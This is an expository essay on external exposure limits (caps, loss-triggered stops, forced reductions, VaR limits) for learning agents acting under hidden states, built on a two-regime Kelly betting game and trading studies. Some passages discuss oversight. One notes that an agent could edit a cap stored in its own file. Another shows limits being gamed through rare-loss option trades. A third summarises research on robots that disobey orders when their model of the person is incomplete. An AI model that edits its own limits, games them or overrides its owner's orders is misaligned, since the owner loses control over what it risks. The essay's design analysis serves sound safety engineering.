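# External Exposure Limits for Learning Agents That Act Under Uncertainty

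## The agent, the hidden state and three kinds of external limit

An external exposure limit is a rule that restricts how much a learning agent can put at risk, and the agent cannot change it. The agent may be a program that trades shares, a controller that doses insulin or a machine that steers. Exposure is what the agent stands to lose or gain from the next change in the world, such as the fraction of its wealth it has bet or the size of its position in a stock.

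Choosing the right exposure is hard because part of the situation is hidden. A trading program observes prices and its own holdings but not whether the market is calm or stressed, and a position that is sensible in a calm market can be ruinous in a stressed one. Designers can train the agent to reduce its exposure when the signs are bad, limit its exposure from outside regardless of what it has learned, or do both. To judge what the external limit adds, they first need to know how a well-trained agent would behave without it.

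### How a learning agent chooses

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, gets a number called the reward, and then faces a new situation. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it can learn only from the rewards, which may be late or noisy.

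The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and it is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Bista shows why the sum matters with the example of a drone that relays wireless signals. The drone gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but it fails its mission when the battery runs out. The policy that training produces is called the learned policy.

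The simplest theory assumes that the agent can see everything relevant to its next decision. When it cannot, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on a hidden state. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, according to the documentation of a POMDP package on R-universe. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence.

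A single observation is a poor guide to a hidden state. An agent can learn far more about a market from forty trades than from one losing trade, so in principle it has to act on its whole history. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes how to compress that history into a belief, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has observed so far. An agent that acts optimally on this belief does as well as one that acts optimally on the full history.

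Bayes' rule keeps the belief up to date. Write b(s) for the old probability of state s, and O(x | s) for the probability of observing x in that state. In the form that *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) gives it, the new probability is

b′(s) = O(x | s) b(s) / Σ O(x | z) b(z)

where the sum runs over all possible states z. States that made the observation likely gain probability at the expense of states that made it unlikely. If the hidden state can itself change between observations, the agent also has to carry the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives that fuller formula.

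According to the same summary, exact beliefs are computationally intractable for any problem of reasonable size. In practice, networks with some memory of the past build their own internal representations of it. These may work well yet contain nothing an engineer could read as "probability of stress: 0.3". The belief-update rule also distributes probability only among the states in the model, so a regime that the designers left out starts at zero and stays there, however bad the losses get.

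### The two-regime betting game

A small betting game makes these ideas exact. The agent wins each bet with probability 0.6 in the good regime and 0.4 in the bad regime. Bets pay even money, so the agent gains an amount equal to its stake when it wins and loses the stake when it doesn't. The regime is drawn at random at the start of each episode, with probability 0.9 of being good, and doesn't change during the episode.

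The agent knows all these numbers but never sees the regime. On each bet it stakes a fraction f of its current wealth, then sees the result, even if it staked nothing. In POMDP terms, the regime is the hidden state, f is the action, and a win or a loss is the observation. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general form of this structure, in which a hidden parameter keeps one value throughout each episode and the belief about it becomes part of the state.

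Suppose the first bet loses. A loss has probability 0.4 in the good regime and 0.6 in the bad one, so Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the good regime = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.857

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A belief of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on the good regime. Each loss multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and each win multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One loss takes the odds from 9 to 1 down to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, the same 0.857. A win and a loss cancel exactly, so the odds depend only on the number of wins minus losses, regardless of their order.

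### How much to stake

Maximising expected wealth can lead to almost certain ruin. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* gives the example of a gambler who wins even-money bets with probability 2/3 and plays for 20 days. To maximise his expected wealth, he must bet everything every day. His expected fortune at the end is about 315 times what he started with, but all of that expectation comes from the 0.0003 probability that he wins every time. A single loss wipes him out, so he finishes with nothing with probability 0.9997.

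Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, maximised the growth rate of wealth instead. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so by the law of large numbers, the average log gain approaches its expected value over many bets if the stake and odds are fixed. Kelly was clear that the logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

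Kelly also acknowledged that his argument does not always apply. If the gambler cannot reinvest his winnings (in Kelly's example, his wife allows him one dollar a week), expected wealth is the right target. If play ends after a set number of bets, the right target depends on how the gambler ranks ruin against a fortune. The log objective fits an agent that reinvests and keeps trading reasonably well.

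With a win probability p, the expected log gain from one bet is

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. If p is 1/2 or less, the best stake is zero.

The agent does not know which p applies, but it can average over the two regimes. With belief b in the good regime, p = 0.6b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.4 + 0.2b. At b = 0.9, this gives p = 0.58 and a stake of 0.16. After an opening loss, p drops to 0.571 and the stake to 0.143.

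Ferguson proves that an agent still learning about the regime need not bet less now and wait for better information. It maximises expected log wealth after any number of bets by applying the one-step rule at each bet with its current probability of winning, without looking ahead. This shortcut fails for expected wealth when the win probability is unknown. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) has a matching result for the long run, with no restriction on how the market behaves.

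The belief is easily put into the formula where the win probability belongs. Ferguson's own answer to an exercise on a game of this kind appears to make this mistake, because the expression it labels as the probability of winning is really the probability that the favourable value is the true one. Here the same mistake would raise the stake from 0.16 to 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and wealth would shrink at a compound average rate of more than a quarter per bet.

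So the ideal policy already responds to risk by cutting the stake after every loss and stopping once losses outnumber wins by six, when its belief in the good regime falls below one half. But it responds slowly. Six straight losses at the start, which happen in about one episode in 120, take wealth from 100 to about 53 before the stake reaches zero. The opening stake of 0.16 is also a compromise between the best stake in the good regime, 0.2, and the best in the bad regime, zero. In the bad regime, staking 0.16 loses about 4.4 per cent of wealth per bet in compound terms. The game also favours the policy by giving it a correct model of the world and exact arithmetic, neither of which a trained network is guaranteed to have.

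### Three limits

An external limit applies after the policy chooses an action and before the action affects the world. Software called the filter checks each proposed action against the limit and passes, changes or rejects it.

Many limits depend on drawdown, which is the fall in wealth from its highest level so far, as a share of that level. An agent whose wealth rises from 100 to 120 and then falls to 90 has a drawdown of 25 per cent, although it has lost only 10 per cent of its starting wealth.

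- An exposure cap sets a maximum size for an order, a position or the total of all positions. In the game: never stake more than 0.10 of wealth.
- A loss-triggered stop closes positions or halts the agent once losses reach a set level. In the game: no more bets in this episode once drawdown reaches 20 per cent.
- A forced reduction shrinks the permitted exposure step by step as losses or measured risk grow. In the game: stake at most 0.20, then at most 0.10 once drawdown reaches 10 per cent, and at most 0.05 once it reaches 20 per cent.

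The levels are only for illustration. Starting from wealth of 100, this is what each rule does to the ideal policy when the first three bets all lose:

| Rule in force | Stakes on bets 1, 2 and 3 | Wealth after three losses | Stake on bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16, 0.143, 0.12 | 63.4 | 0.091 |
| Exposure cap | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 72.9 | 0.091 |
| Loss-triggered stop | 0.16, 0.143, 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
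| Forced reduction | 0.16, 0.10, 0.05 | 71.8 | 0.05 |

All three limits save roughly the same amount here, but they sacrifice growth in different ways. The cap reduces growth from the first bet, in both good and bad episodes, and no longer binds by the fourth. The stop sacrifices no growth until it triggers, then gives up all later growth. That can be a lot, because the regime is still good with probability 0.73 after three opening losses. The forced reduction lets the agent keep betting at a smaller stake.

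Trading systems use all three. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies on trading agents built on large language models, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) give as examples a ceiling of 10 per cent of the portfolio in any one stock, a halt to trading at 5 per cent below the peak, and positions that shrink as market volatility rises. They found that these studies often mention hard limits and kill switches in passing but rarely specify them in enough detail to reproduce.

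### Penalties and prompts are not external limits

A designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever exposure is too large, so that training discourages it. Bista points out that the learned policy may still violate the constraint if the penalties are too weak.

In the betting game, a small penalty may not keep the agent's stake within a limit of 0.10. At a belief of 0.9, staking 0.16 instead of 0.10 raises the expected log gain (in natural logarithms) from 0.0110 to 0.0129. If the reward subtracts 0.001 for every stake above 0.10, the penalty is smaller than this increase, so the best policy still stakes 0.16. A penalty of 0.002 is enough at that belief. But as the belief approaches 1, the gain from exceeding 0.10 grows to about 0.005, and the best policy exceeds the limit again. The penalty therefore fails when the agent is most confident, and with a hidden state the agent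 can be very confident and wrong. A much larger penalty would be enough at every belief in this game, but it would still work only through what the policy has learned, and nobody can promise how a network will act in a situation that its training never included.

In an agent built on a language model, a limit written into the prompt, such as "never stake more than a tenth", is one more input to the same model that chooses the stake. The model might well follow the limit nearly every time, but it would still be making the decision. Xia and colleagues describe adaptation through the prompt as temporary and bounded by the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. They argue that a deployed agent needs safety layers outside the model's reasoning because language models can hallucinate, become overconfident or be misled by adversarial text. This is an engineering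 argument, not a measurement of how often models ignore such instructions.

One can test whether a limit is external by checking what order reaches the market when the policy proposes a stake of 0.16 and the limit is 0.10. If the limit is a penalty or a prompt, the order is still for 0.16, whereas a filter that trims oversized stakes reduces it to 0.10. A cap stored in a file that the agent can edit is not external either, because the agent could raise the cap and send the order for 0.16.

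## Deciding what to leave to the learned policy

A filter that trims a stake from 0.16 to 0.10 makes the ideal agent in the betting game worse off by its own objective. Every external limit that binds has this effect if the agent's model of the world is correct, its objective is what the owner wants, and training has found the best policy. Anyone who proposes a limit should therefore be able to say which of these conditions fails.

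### Why a limit cannot help an ideal policy

An optimal policy scores at least as well on its objective as any other rule for turning past observations into actions. A policy with a filter that reduces some of its stakes is also such a rule, so it cannot beat the optimal policy. In the betting game, expected log gain has a single peak as the stake varies, so an agent following the optimal policy loses some of that gain on every bet where the limit lowers its stake.

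This argument still holds when the agent can't observe the regime. In *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, Browne and Whitt (1996) derived optimal policies for gamblers who maximise log wealth without observing the parameters of the game. A limit that binds on such a policy still lowers expected log wealth. The shortfall also compounds. According to *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016), when the odds are fixed and known, the ratio of a log-optimal bettor's wealth to that of someone who always bets differently grows without bound, with probability one.

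The argument assumes that the rest of the world reacts only to the agent's orders. If a lender offers a fund better terms because it has a published cap, those terms may offset the cap's cost.

A stop that fires on past losses uses no information that a policy with memory lacks, because the policy can compute drawdown from the record of bets. The stop also ignores some of that record. For example, the stop at 20 per cent drawdown fires if the first two bets lose, when drawdown is 28 per cent and the belief in the good regime is 0.80. It also fires if the agent wins six bets and then loses two, when drawdown is 35 per cent but the belief is 0.98 and wealth is 76 per cent above its starting level. The ideal policy would treat these two situations very differently. However, a loss trigger does supply some missing history to a policy that receives only the latest price.

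### How long a correct belief takes to turn

Suppose the regime is in fact bad. Each win adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the log odds on the good regime, and each loss subtracts the same amount. Losses make up 60 per cent of results, so the log odds fall by an average of (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.405 = 0.081 per bet. They start at ln 9, which gives an average time to even odds of

ln 9 / 0.081 ≈ 27 bets

This assumes a smooth fall, but the odds move in steps, and the stake reaches zero only when losses outnumber wins by six. That lead grows by 0.2 per bet on average, so reaching six takes an average of 30 bets.

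Until the stake first reaches zero, the ideal agent's wealth after w wins and l losses, as a multiple of its starting wealth, is

0.9 × 1.2^w × 0.8^l + 0.1 × 0.8^w × 1.2^l

The agent behaves as if it had given 90 per cent of its money to a bettor who always stakes 0.2 on winning and 10 per cent to one who always stakes 0.2 on losing. It loses the least wealth on the way to a zero stake if it loses six bets in a row, which leaves 53.5 per cent of the starting wealth. Each extra pair of a win and a loss multiplies wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Reaching a zero stake takes 30 bets on average, and after 30 bets, with 12 wins and 18 losses, only about 33 per cent is left.

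An agent that could see the bad regime would stake nothing and lose nothing, so in that sense all of this loss comes from not seeing the regime. In a good episode, the loss from not seeing the regime is much smaller. The first term of the formula is 0.9 times the wealth of an agent that knows the regime is good, so the learning agent never falls more than a tenth behind. *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model* (Despons, Peliti and Lacoste, 2022) studies this kind of gap for a gambler who learns by Bayesian inference, and defines regret as the difference between the gambler's growth rate and the best possible one.

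But the size of the loss also depends on the objective. A second agent with the same beliefs that stakes half as much on each bet has 73.9 per cent of its wealth left after six straight losses. It loses about 26 percentage points, compared with 46.5 for the first agent, so about 20 points of the first agent's loss comes from choosing full stakes. If the second agent were more cautious, more of the loss would be attributed to the objective. Halving the stakes also gives up about a quarter of the expected log gain on the opening bet.

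The log objective allows deep drawdowns even when the regime is known. An agent that knows the regime is good stakes 0.2 of its wealth each time, and six straight losses leave it with 26 per cent of its starting wealth. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) likewise describes Kelly betting as the most profitable choice in the long run but very risky in the short term.

### When the belief is wrong

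Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.9 that an episode is good, but only 60 per cent are. The opening bet then wins with probability 0.52, and the right stake is 0.04. The agent instead stakes 0.16 and loses an average of 0.0065 in log wealth on that bet. A cap of 0.10 would reduce the average loss to 0.0010.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a general formula for even-money bets with a win probability near one half. If the true probability is 0.5 + δ and the gambler stakes a fraction a, the growth rate is approximately

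2aδ − a²/2

The best stake is 2δ, and staking twice that produces no growth. When the gambler's estimates scatter around the truth with standard deviation σ, growth falls even if the estimates are right on average. Under the paper's formula, the growth rate is about 76 per cent of the best rate when σ is half of δ, and 24 per cent when σ equals δ.

*Never Go Full Kelly* points out that overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence, but how much more depends on the size of the edge. With a win probability of 0.8, the best stake is 0.6 and the expected log gain is 0.193. Staking 0.3 too little reduces the gain to 0.139, while staking 0.3 too much reduces it to 0.053. In the two-regime game, the edge is so small that errors of 0.10 in either direction reduce the gain by nearly the same amount. The asymmetry is therefore a poor reason for a cap in that game, and a better one is that the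 belief may be far off.

Calibration data can show whether the agent's belief of 0.9 is right. If it is, the agent's opening bets should win 58 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 52 per cent by two standard errors takes about 280 opening bets, each from a separate episode because bets within an episode share a regime.

Correcting the agent's belief works better than capping its stake once the 280 episodes have been collected, because a corrected agent stakes 0.04 while a capped one still stakes 0.10. The cap is useful before then, and also if the share of good episodes drifts faster than anyone can measure it. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) notes that the proof of Kelly's optimality assumes that the bettor knows the true probabilities, which nobody does in practice, and that bettors commonly use modified versions of the rule.

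### What a better belief is worth in trading

In *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026) tested how much an agent gains from explicit regime probabilities. Their agents traded a simulated price that kept returning to a long-run level. The agents never observed this level, which switched at random between 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. In a harder setting the speed of return also switched, and in the hardest the volatility did too. Agents could hold up to ten units long or short, and their reward was trading profit minus transaction costs.

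All three of the main agents used a gated recurrent unit, a type of network that carries a running summary of past inputs. They differed in what the trading policy received from it, alongside the current price and the agent's holdings:

- The probability agent received an estimated probability for each long-run level.
- The memory agent received the network's internal state, with no labels attached.
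- The forecast agent received a prediction of the next price.

Each agent then traded 500 test episodes of 2,000 steps. These are the average total rewards, with standard deviations in brackets:

| What switches | Probability agent | Memory agent | Forecast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 25.65 (3.35) | 15.70 (1.39) | 8.69 (0.60) |
| Level and speed | 15.59 (3.83) | 8.08 (1.54) | 2.95 (0.30) |
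| Level, speed and volatility | 4.51 (3.75) | 1.29 (3.49) | −0.07 (0.11) |

The probability agent had the best average result in every setting. In the first two, its worst episodes were also less bad than the other agents'. When volatility switched as well, the forecast agent did better in its worst episodes because it hardly traded, but it earned nothing on average. Macrì and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse investor who wants a profit would probably still choose the probability agent. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what the investor wants, and the reward contained no term for bad outcomes.

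These results support the view that improving the policy is the better remedy. In the simplest setting, supplying regime probabilities instead of unlabelled memory raised the average reward by more than 60 per cent, and no limit could have produced that gain. The comparison somewhat favours the probability agent, though, because its network trained on the true regimes, which are available in a simulator but not in a market. An agent that could see the true level earned 110.17 in the same setting, more than four times as much as the probability agent. Part of that gap is unavoidable when the state is hidden, so better learning could close only some of it.

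The researchers also trained agents on a few days of prices for Intel shares and a semiconductor fund, then tested them on 5 September 2025. The probability agent made a profit of 1.296 in the study's normalised units, and the memory agent lost 0.643. A single day is very little evidence, and the probability agent's average reward per step was only slightly larger than its standard error. Macrì and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

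None of the experiments added an external limit to some agents but not others, so they don't show whether a tighter cap would have improved the probability agent's worst outcomes without worsening its other results too much.

### When the objective leaves something out

An agent can have a perfect belief and still pursue the wrong goal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed a related case in which a robot infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to obey. If the robot's model is right, acting on the inferred preferences never does worse in expectation than always obeying. This parallels the argument against exposure limits, with orders in place of the limit.

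The result changes when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. In the simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, and the robot still did better than an always-obedient one. This shows that an agent's skill at pursuing its objective is no protection when the objective is incomplete, though the parallel with exposure limits is loose because a fixed cap doesn't respond to the situation as a person's orders do.

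Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect features missing from the robot's model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order. After each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would have led it to choose the same action. They nearly always would if the model is complete and the estimation method is right. If they often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

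A trading firm could look for similar evidence in its own records. If the owner keeps cutting positions by hand after a 15 per cent drawdown, and the reward doesn't include drawdown, the reward is incomplete.

If the owner's concern can be written into the policy's objective, retraining is also better than an external limit, because the policy can then weigh the concern at every bet. For example, *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (Markov, 2025) adds the variance of utility to the quantity that the investor maximises. With log utility, this gives a natural explanation for the half-sized Kelly stakes that many practitioners use.

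An owner often can't say how much growth they would give up to avoid a 20 per cent drawdown, even if they know that a lender will close the account at 30 per cent. Designers could put the lender's rule into the training environment and let the agent observe its drawdown. An ideal agent would then bet less as it approached the lender's threshold, but a real one might not. An external limit set at a safe distance from the threshold doesn't require the owner to weigh growth against drawdown, and the agent doesn't need retraining when the lender changes the terms.

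### When training missed a state

Omitting a state from the agent's model isn't always harmful. Suppose the betting game has a third regime that the model omits, in which bets win with probability 0.2. The agent can never identify this regime. But losses outnumber wins by an average of 0.6 per bet, so the agent mistakes it for the ordinary bad regime and correctly stops betting, after ten bets on average.

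Sudden losses are more dangerous. Suppose that in a rare state a losing bet costs five times the stake, as can happen to a trader who has sold options. An agent that stakes 0.16 of its wealth then loses 80 per cent of it in one bet, before its belief can change. A stop at 20 per cent drawdown takes effect only after this loss, so the overshoot, which is the loss beyond the limit that occurs before the limit can act, is 60 percentage points. A cap on the stake of 0.10 of wealth, if already in force, would have limited the loss to 50 per cent.

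The slower kind of failure can be detected when the results fit no regime in the model. The bad regime should produce 16 wins in 40 bets, with a standard deviation of about 3. The omitted regime produces 8 on average, which would be surprising in either regime the agent knows. The agent's belief doesn't reveal this problem, because the agent becomes almost certain that it is in the bad regime. Evidence of sudden losses has to come from elsewhere, such as longer price histories or other markets.

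In a milder case, from the trading test on 5 September, one of the comparison strategies assumed a single fixed long-run price. It made substantial profits early in the day, then lost them and finished with a small loss. Macrì and colleagues attribute this decline partly to the fixed price level, which could not adapt when the regime switched.

Designers should add rare states to the training simulator when they can describe them. A policy trained this way may learn to reduce its stake only when a jump is likely, which sacrifices less reward than a permanent cap. But training requires a probability for the rare state, which is hard to estimate because the state is rare. To set a cap, designers only need to guess the size of the jump and decide how much loss is tolerable.

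### When nobody can check the policy

Even a good policy may be impossible to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a network stakes more than 0.10 in fewer than one episode in 10,000, an owner needs about 30,000 independent test episodes without a violation, and the result holds only if live conditions resemble the tests. A filter that caps each proposed stake at 0.10 can give stronger assurance, because an engineer can read the rule and test it directly.

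This argument applies only where checking the policy is impractical. The ideal policy in the betting game is a short formula, so it is easy to check that its stake never exceeds 0.2. If engineers can establish a similar bound for a trained network, or can replace the network with a simpler policy that performs nearly as well, this argument no longer supports a limit.

The assurance is also narrow, because the cap limits only the size of each bet. An agent that stakes 0.10 of its wealth on every bet in the bad regime obeys the cap and still typically loses half its wealth in about 28 bets. Limiting cumulative losses also requires a stop or a forced reduction.

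| Failure | Limit that could address it | What the limit leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A correct belief turns slowly in a bad regime | None, if the objective is right | The regime is still hidden, and the agent needs better observations |
| The belief overstates the edge | Exposure cap | A stake below the cap can still be too large |
| The objective ignores drawdown | Forced reduction, or a loss-triggered stop if the owner has a fixed line | Both also act during unlucky runs in a good regime |
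| Training missed a state with sudden losses | Exposure cap, already in force | Someone has to guess how large the jump could be |
| Training missed a state with steady losses | Loss-triggered stop | The agent loses money until the stop fires |
| Nobody can verify the policy | Exposure cap with a loss-triggered stop | The policy can still perform badly within both limits |

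## Choosing what to cap and how high

An exposure cap works only if it applies to the right quantity. If a trading agent has $100,000 of its own money and a limit of $5,000 on any single order, the limit blocks a mistaken order for $50,000, but the agent can still send ten orders of $5,000 for the same stock.

A cap on the position closes that gap, because the filter adds each order to what the agent already holds. With a cap of $20,000 in any one stock, the agent can still borrow money and hold $20,000 in each of ten stocks. A cap on leverage, which is the total value of all positions divided by the agent's own wealth, prevents this. The total has to add the value of long positions, which gain when a price rises, to the value of short positions, which gain when it falls. If short positions were subtracted instead, an agent that is long $60,000 of one bank and short $60,000 of another would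 appear to have no exposure, even though it loses on both if the first falls and the second rises.

Even without borrowing, five positions of $20,000 in five banks may in effect be one $100,000 bet on banking. A group cap, such as $30,000 for all banks together, limits the combined exposure, but someone has to define the groups. Shares that moved separately in a calm market may fall together in a stressed one, so it is safer to group them by a shared cause, such as the same industry or event, than by past correlation. Similarly, the designer of an insulin-dosing agent can cap either each dose or all the insulin still active in the body.

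All these caps are set in money, and the same amount can carry very different risks. $20,000 in short-term government bonds is much safer than $20,000 in a volatile share, and someone who sells an option for $1,000 may later owe many times that. A cap on estimated loss puts these positions on a common scale, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

### When the cap depends on an estimate

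Value at risk (VaR) is a common estimate of this kind. It is the loss that a portfolio has a chosen probability of exceeding over a chosen period. If the one-day VaR at the 1 per cent level is $2,000, the portfolio can be expected to lose more than $2,000 on about one day in 100, but VaR doesn't indicate how large those losses would be.

Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, show how a VaR limit turns into a cap on position size. They assume that a risk manager recalculates VaR continuously, each time treating the current position as fixed for the next period. If returns follow a normal distribution and the interest rate is zero, the largest long position is

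R / (zσ√Δ − μΔ)

where R is the loss limit, σ the volatility, μ the expected return and Δ the length of the period. At the 1 per cent level, z is 2.33. If the expected return is high enough relative to the volatility, the denominator is no longer positive and the limit allows a long position of any size. Over one day the expected return is usually small enough to ignore.

Suppose the loss limit is 2 per cent of wealth and the daily volatility is 1 per cent. The cap is then 0.02 / 0.0233, or about 0.86 of wealth. If volatility jumps to 4 per cent, the cap should fall to about 0.21. But an estimator that averages over the past three months may still give a figure close to 1 per cent, which leaves the cap near 0.86. The one-day-in-100 loss is then 8 per cent of wealth instead of 2. A fixed cap of 0.20 would have kept that loss to about 1.9 per cent even if nobody had noticed the change. In calm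 markets, though, the fixed cap holds the agent to less than a quarter of the exposure that the VaR limit would allow.

Another problem with using the agent's own belief in the estimate is that overconfidence raises the cap, which was meant to guard against overconfidence. Suppose the calculation mixes a calm regime with 1 per cent volatility and a stressed one with 4 per cent, weighted by the agent's belief in each. The cap is 0.39 when the agent's belief in the calm regime is 0.9, and 0.82 when that belief is 0.99. An agent that wrongly becomes more certain that the regime is calm can therefore double its position.

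A fixed cap also depends on someone's judgement about how bad things could get, which may be wrong. But the cap doesn't change with the agent's belief, and anyone can inspect it before trading starts.

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show what can happen when a limit depends on a model. In January of that year, the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row because of very large derivative positions. According to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office switched to a new VaR model on 30 January, and measured VaR immediately fell by about half. The bank later found that it had implemented the model incorrectly and returned to the old one. A Senate report, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), found that the new model allowed the office to end its breach and take on substantially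 riskier trades. The positions eventually cost the bank at least $6.2 billion. The limit also wasn't really external, since the office taking the risk could change how that risk was measured.

### How a VaR limit can increase the worst losses

VaR's second weakness is that, even when estimated correctly, it does not reflect the size of the rarest losses. Suppose that in the betting game one bet in 200 costs the agent five times its stake. VaR at the 1 per cent level is then just the stake, because the larger loss is too rare to affect it. A VaR limit of 0.10 therefore allows the agent to stake 0.10 of its wealth, which can lose it half its wealth in one bet.

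An agent that knows the rule may do more than overlook such losses. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) studied an investor who maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below a floor at or under a set level, such as 1 per cent. The investor trades continuously and can, in effect, buy a payoff for each future state of the economy, with payoffs in the worst states costing the most.

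The cheapest way to obey the limit is to guarantee the floor in moderately bad states and leave the worst 1 per cent uninsured. Paying for this guarantee leaves the investor with less wealth in all the other states, including the worst ones, so very large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit. In some falling markets, the investor also takes more risk than an unconstrained one to try to get back above the floor.

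This effect is small in Basak and Shapiro's calculations. In the cases they tabulate, an investor with a VaR limit lost 1 to 10 per cent more in the worst states than an investor with no limit. Their results are better evidence that a VaR limit fails to reduce the worst losses than that it makes them much larger.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss below the floor, measured at present value. Every extra dollar of loss then counts against the limit, so the investor partly insures the worst states too. In those states the investor has at least as much wealth as an unconstrained investor, and at no point takes more risk than one. They compared this rule with the VaR rule for an investor with log utility, a floor at 90 per cent of starting wealth, a 5 per cent VaR probability and an expected-loss limit of 1 per cent of wealth. Losses in the worst states were almost twice as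 large under the VaR rule as under the expected-loss rule over three months, and almost five times as large over a year.

Expected shortfall is a related measure that averages the losses in the worst outcomes. In the betting example, half of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes cost five times the stake and the other half cost the stake, so the expected shortfall is three times the stake. A limit of 0.10 on this measure allows a stake of only 0.033.

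A limit's effect depends on when it applies. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008) found that a VaR limit recalculated throughout trading always gives the trader less exposure and a lower probability of extreme losses than an unconstrained trader has. In that model, an expected-shortfall limit can be converted into an equivalent VaR limit. Basak and Shapiro, however, report that their optimal strategy keeps its structure when the constraint applies repeatedly. The findings probably differ because a limit on wealth at set dates leaves the investor free to take risks between those dates, whereas a limit on current holdings does not. The thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* added an intermediate check and found that it reduced risk-taking in extreme conditions, and that expected-loss limits did better than VaR limits.

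A filter checks every order, so it is closer to the continuous case. Basak and Shapiro's warning matters more for a VaR target on wealth at the end of a month or a training episode.

Even a continuous limit can fail when an agent can trade options. Armstrong and colleagues studied traders who share in profits but can walk away from losses, and who therefore care little about the size of extreme losses. A sufficiently strict continuous limit restrained these traders when they could trade only the underlying asset. With access to options, they could stay within an expected-shortfall limit while repeatedly trading contracts that usually made a small gain and very rarely lost a huge amount. A learning agent may have similar incentives if its reward is profit and training episodes end when its account is empty. For such an agent, the filter should count each option at its largest possible loss,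 or block the sale of options whose loss has no upper bound.

### Three ways to set the level

The simplest method is to divide the loss the owner can tolerate by an assumed worst price move. If the owner can tolerate losing 5 per cent of wealth, and the price could fall 25 per cent before the agent closes its position, the largest exposure is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20 per cent of wealth.

The assumed price fall has to cover the time it takes to sell, so a position that takes three days to unwind needs an estimate of how far the price could fall in three days. The 20 per cent cap also has to apply to the combined total of all positions that could fall together, because five positions of that size would lose 25 per cent of wealth if they all fell by 25 per cent. If the price falls by 40 per cent instead, a position at the cap loses 8 per cent of wealth.

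This method uses no probabilities, so a mistaken belief can't make it go wrong. In the betting game, a losing bet costs the whole stake, so the same loss budget gives a cap of 0.05. But the budget covers only one shock, and 14 straight losses at that stake would still take more than half the agent's wealth.

A second method sets the cap at a fraction of the log-growth stake. At a win probability of 0.58, half of that stake is 0.08. The designer should calculate the cap from a reference probability fixed in advance, because an overconfident agent would raise its own cap if the filter used the agent's current belief.

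The third method limits the probability of a deep loss. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, by Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, finds a stake for which the probability that wealth ever falls below a share α of its starting value is less than a chosen limit β. They measure the fall from starting wealth, not from the highest wealth reached so far. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* uses the same bound for sports bets.

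Let λ = ln β / ln α. In the betting game, the condition is

p(1 + f)^−λ + (1 − p)(1 − f)^−λ ≤ 1

The left side is the average factor by which one bet multiplies wealth^−λ, which grows as wealth falls. If this factor is at most 1, the average of wealth^−λ never rises above its starting value of 1. Whenever wealth falls below α, wealth^−λ exceeds α^−λ. The probability of that happening must therefore be less than α^λ, which equals β.

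If the chance of ever falling below 70 per cent of starting wealth must be at most 10 per cent, λ is ln 0.1 / ln 0.7 ≈ 6.46. With p known to be 0.58, a numerical search over f shows that the largest allowed stake is about 0.043. The quadratic approximation in the same paper gives nearly the same answer without a search: 2(2p − 1) / (λ + 1) = 0.32 / 7.46 ≈ 0.043.

The table compares this stake with simple fractions of the log-growth stake, again with p known to be 0.58 and independent bets:

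| Stake | Share of the log-growth stake | Expected log gain per bet | Upper bound on the chance of ever falling below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | All | 0.0129 | 70% |
| 0.08 | Half | 0.0096 | 34% |
| 0.043 | 27% | 0.0060 | 10% |
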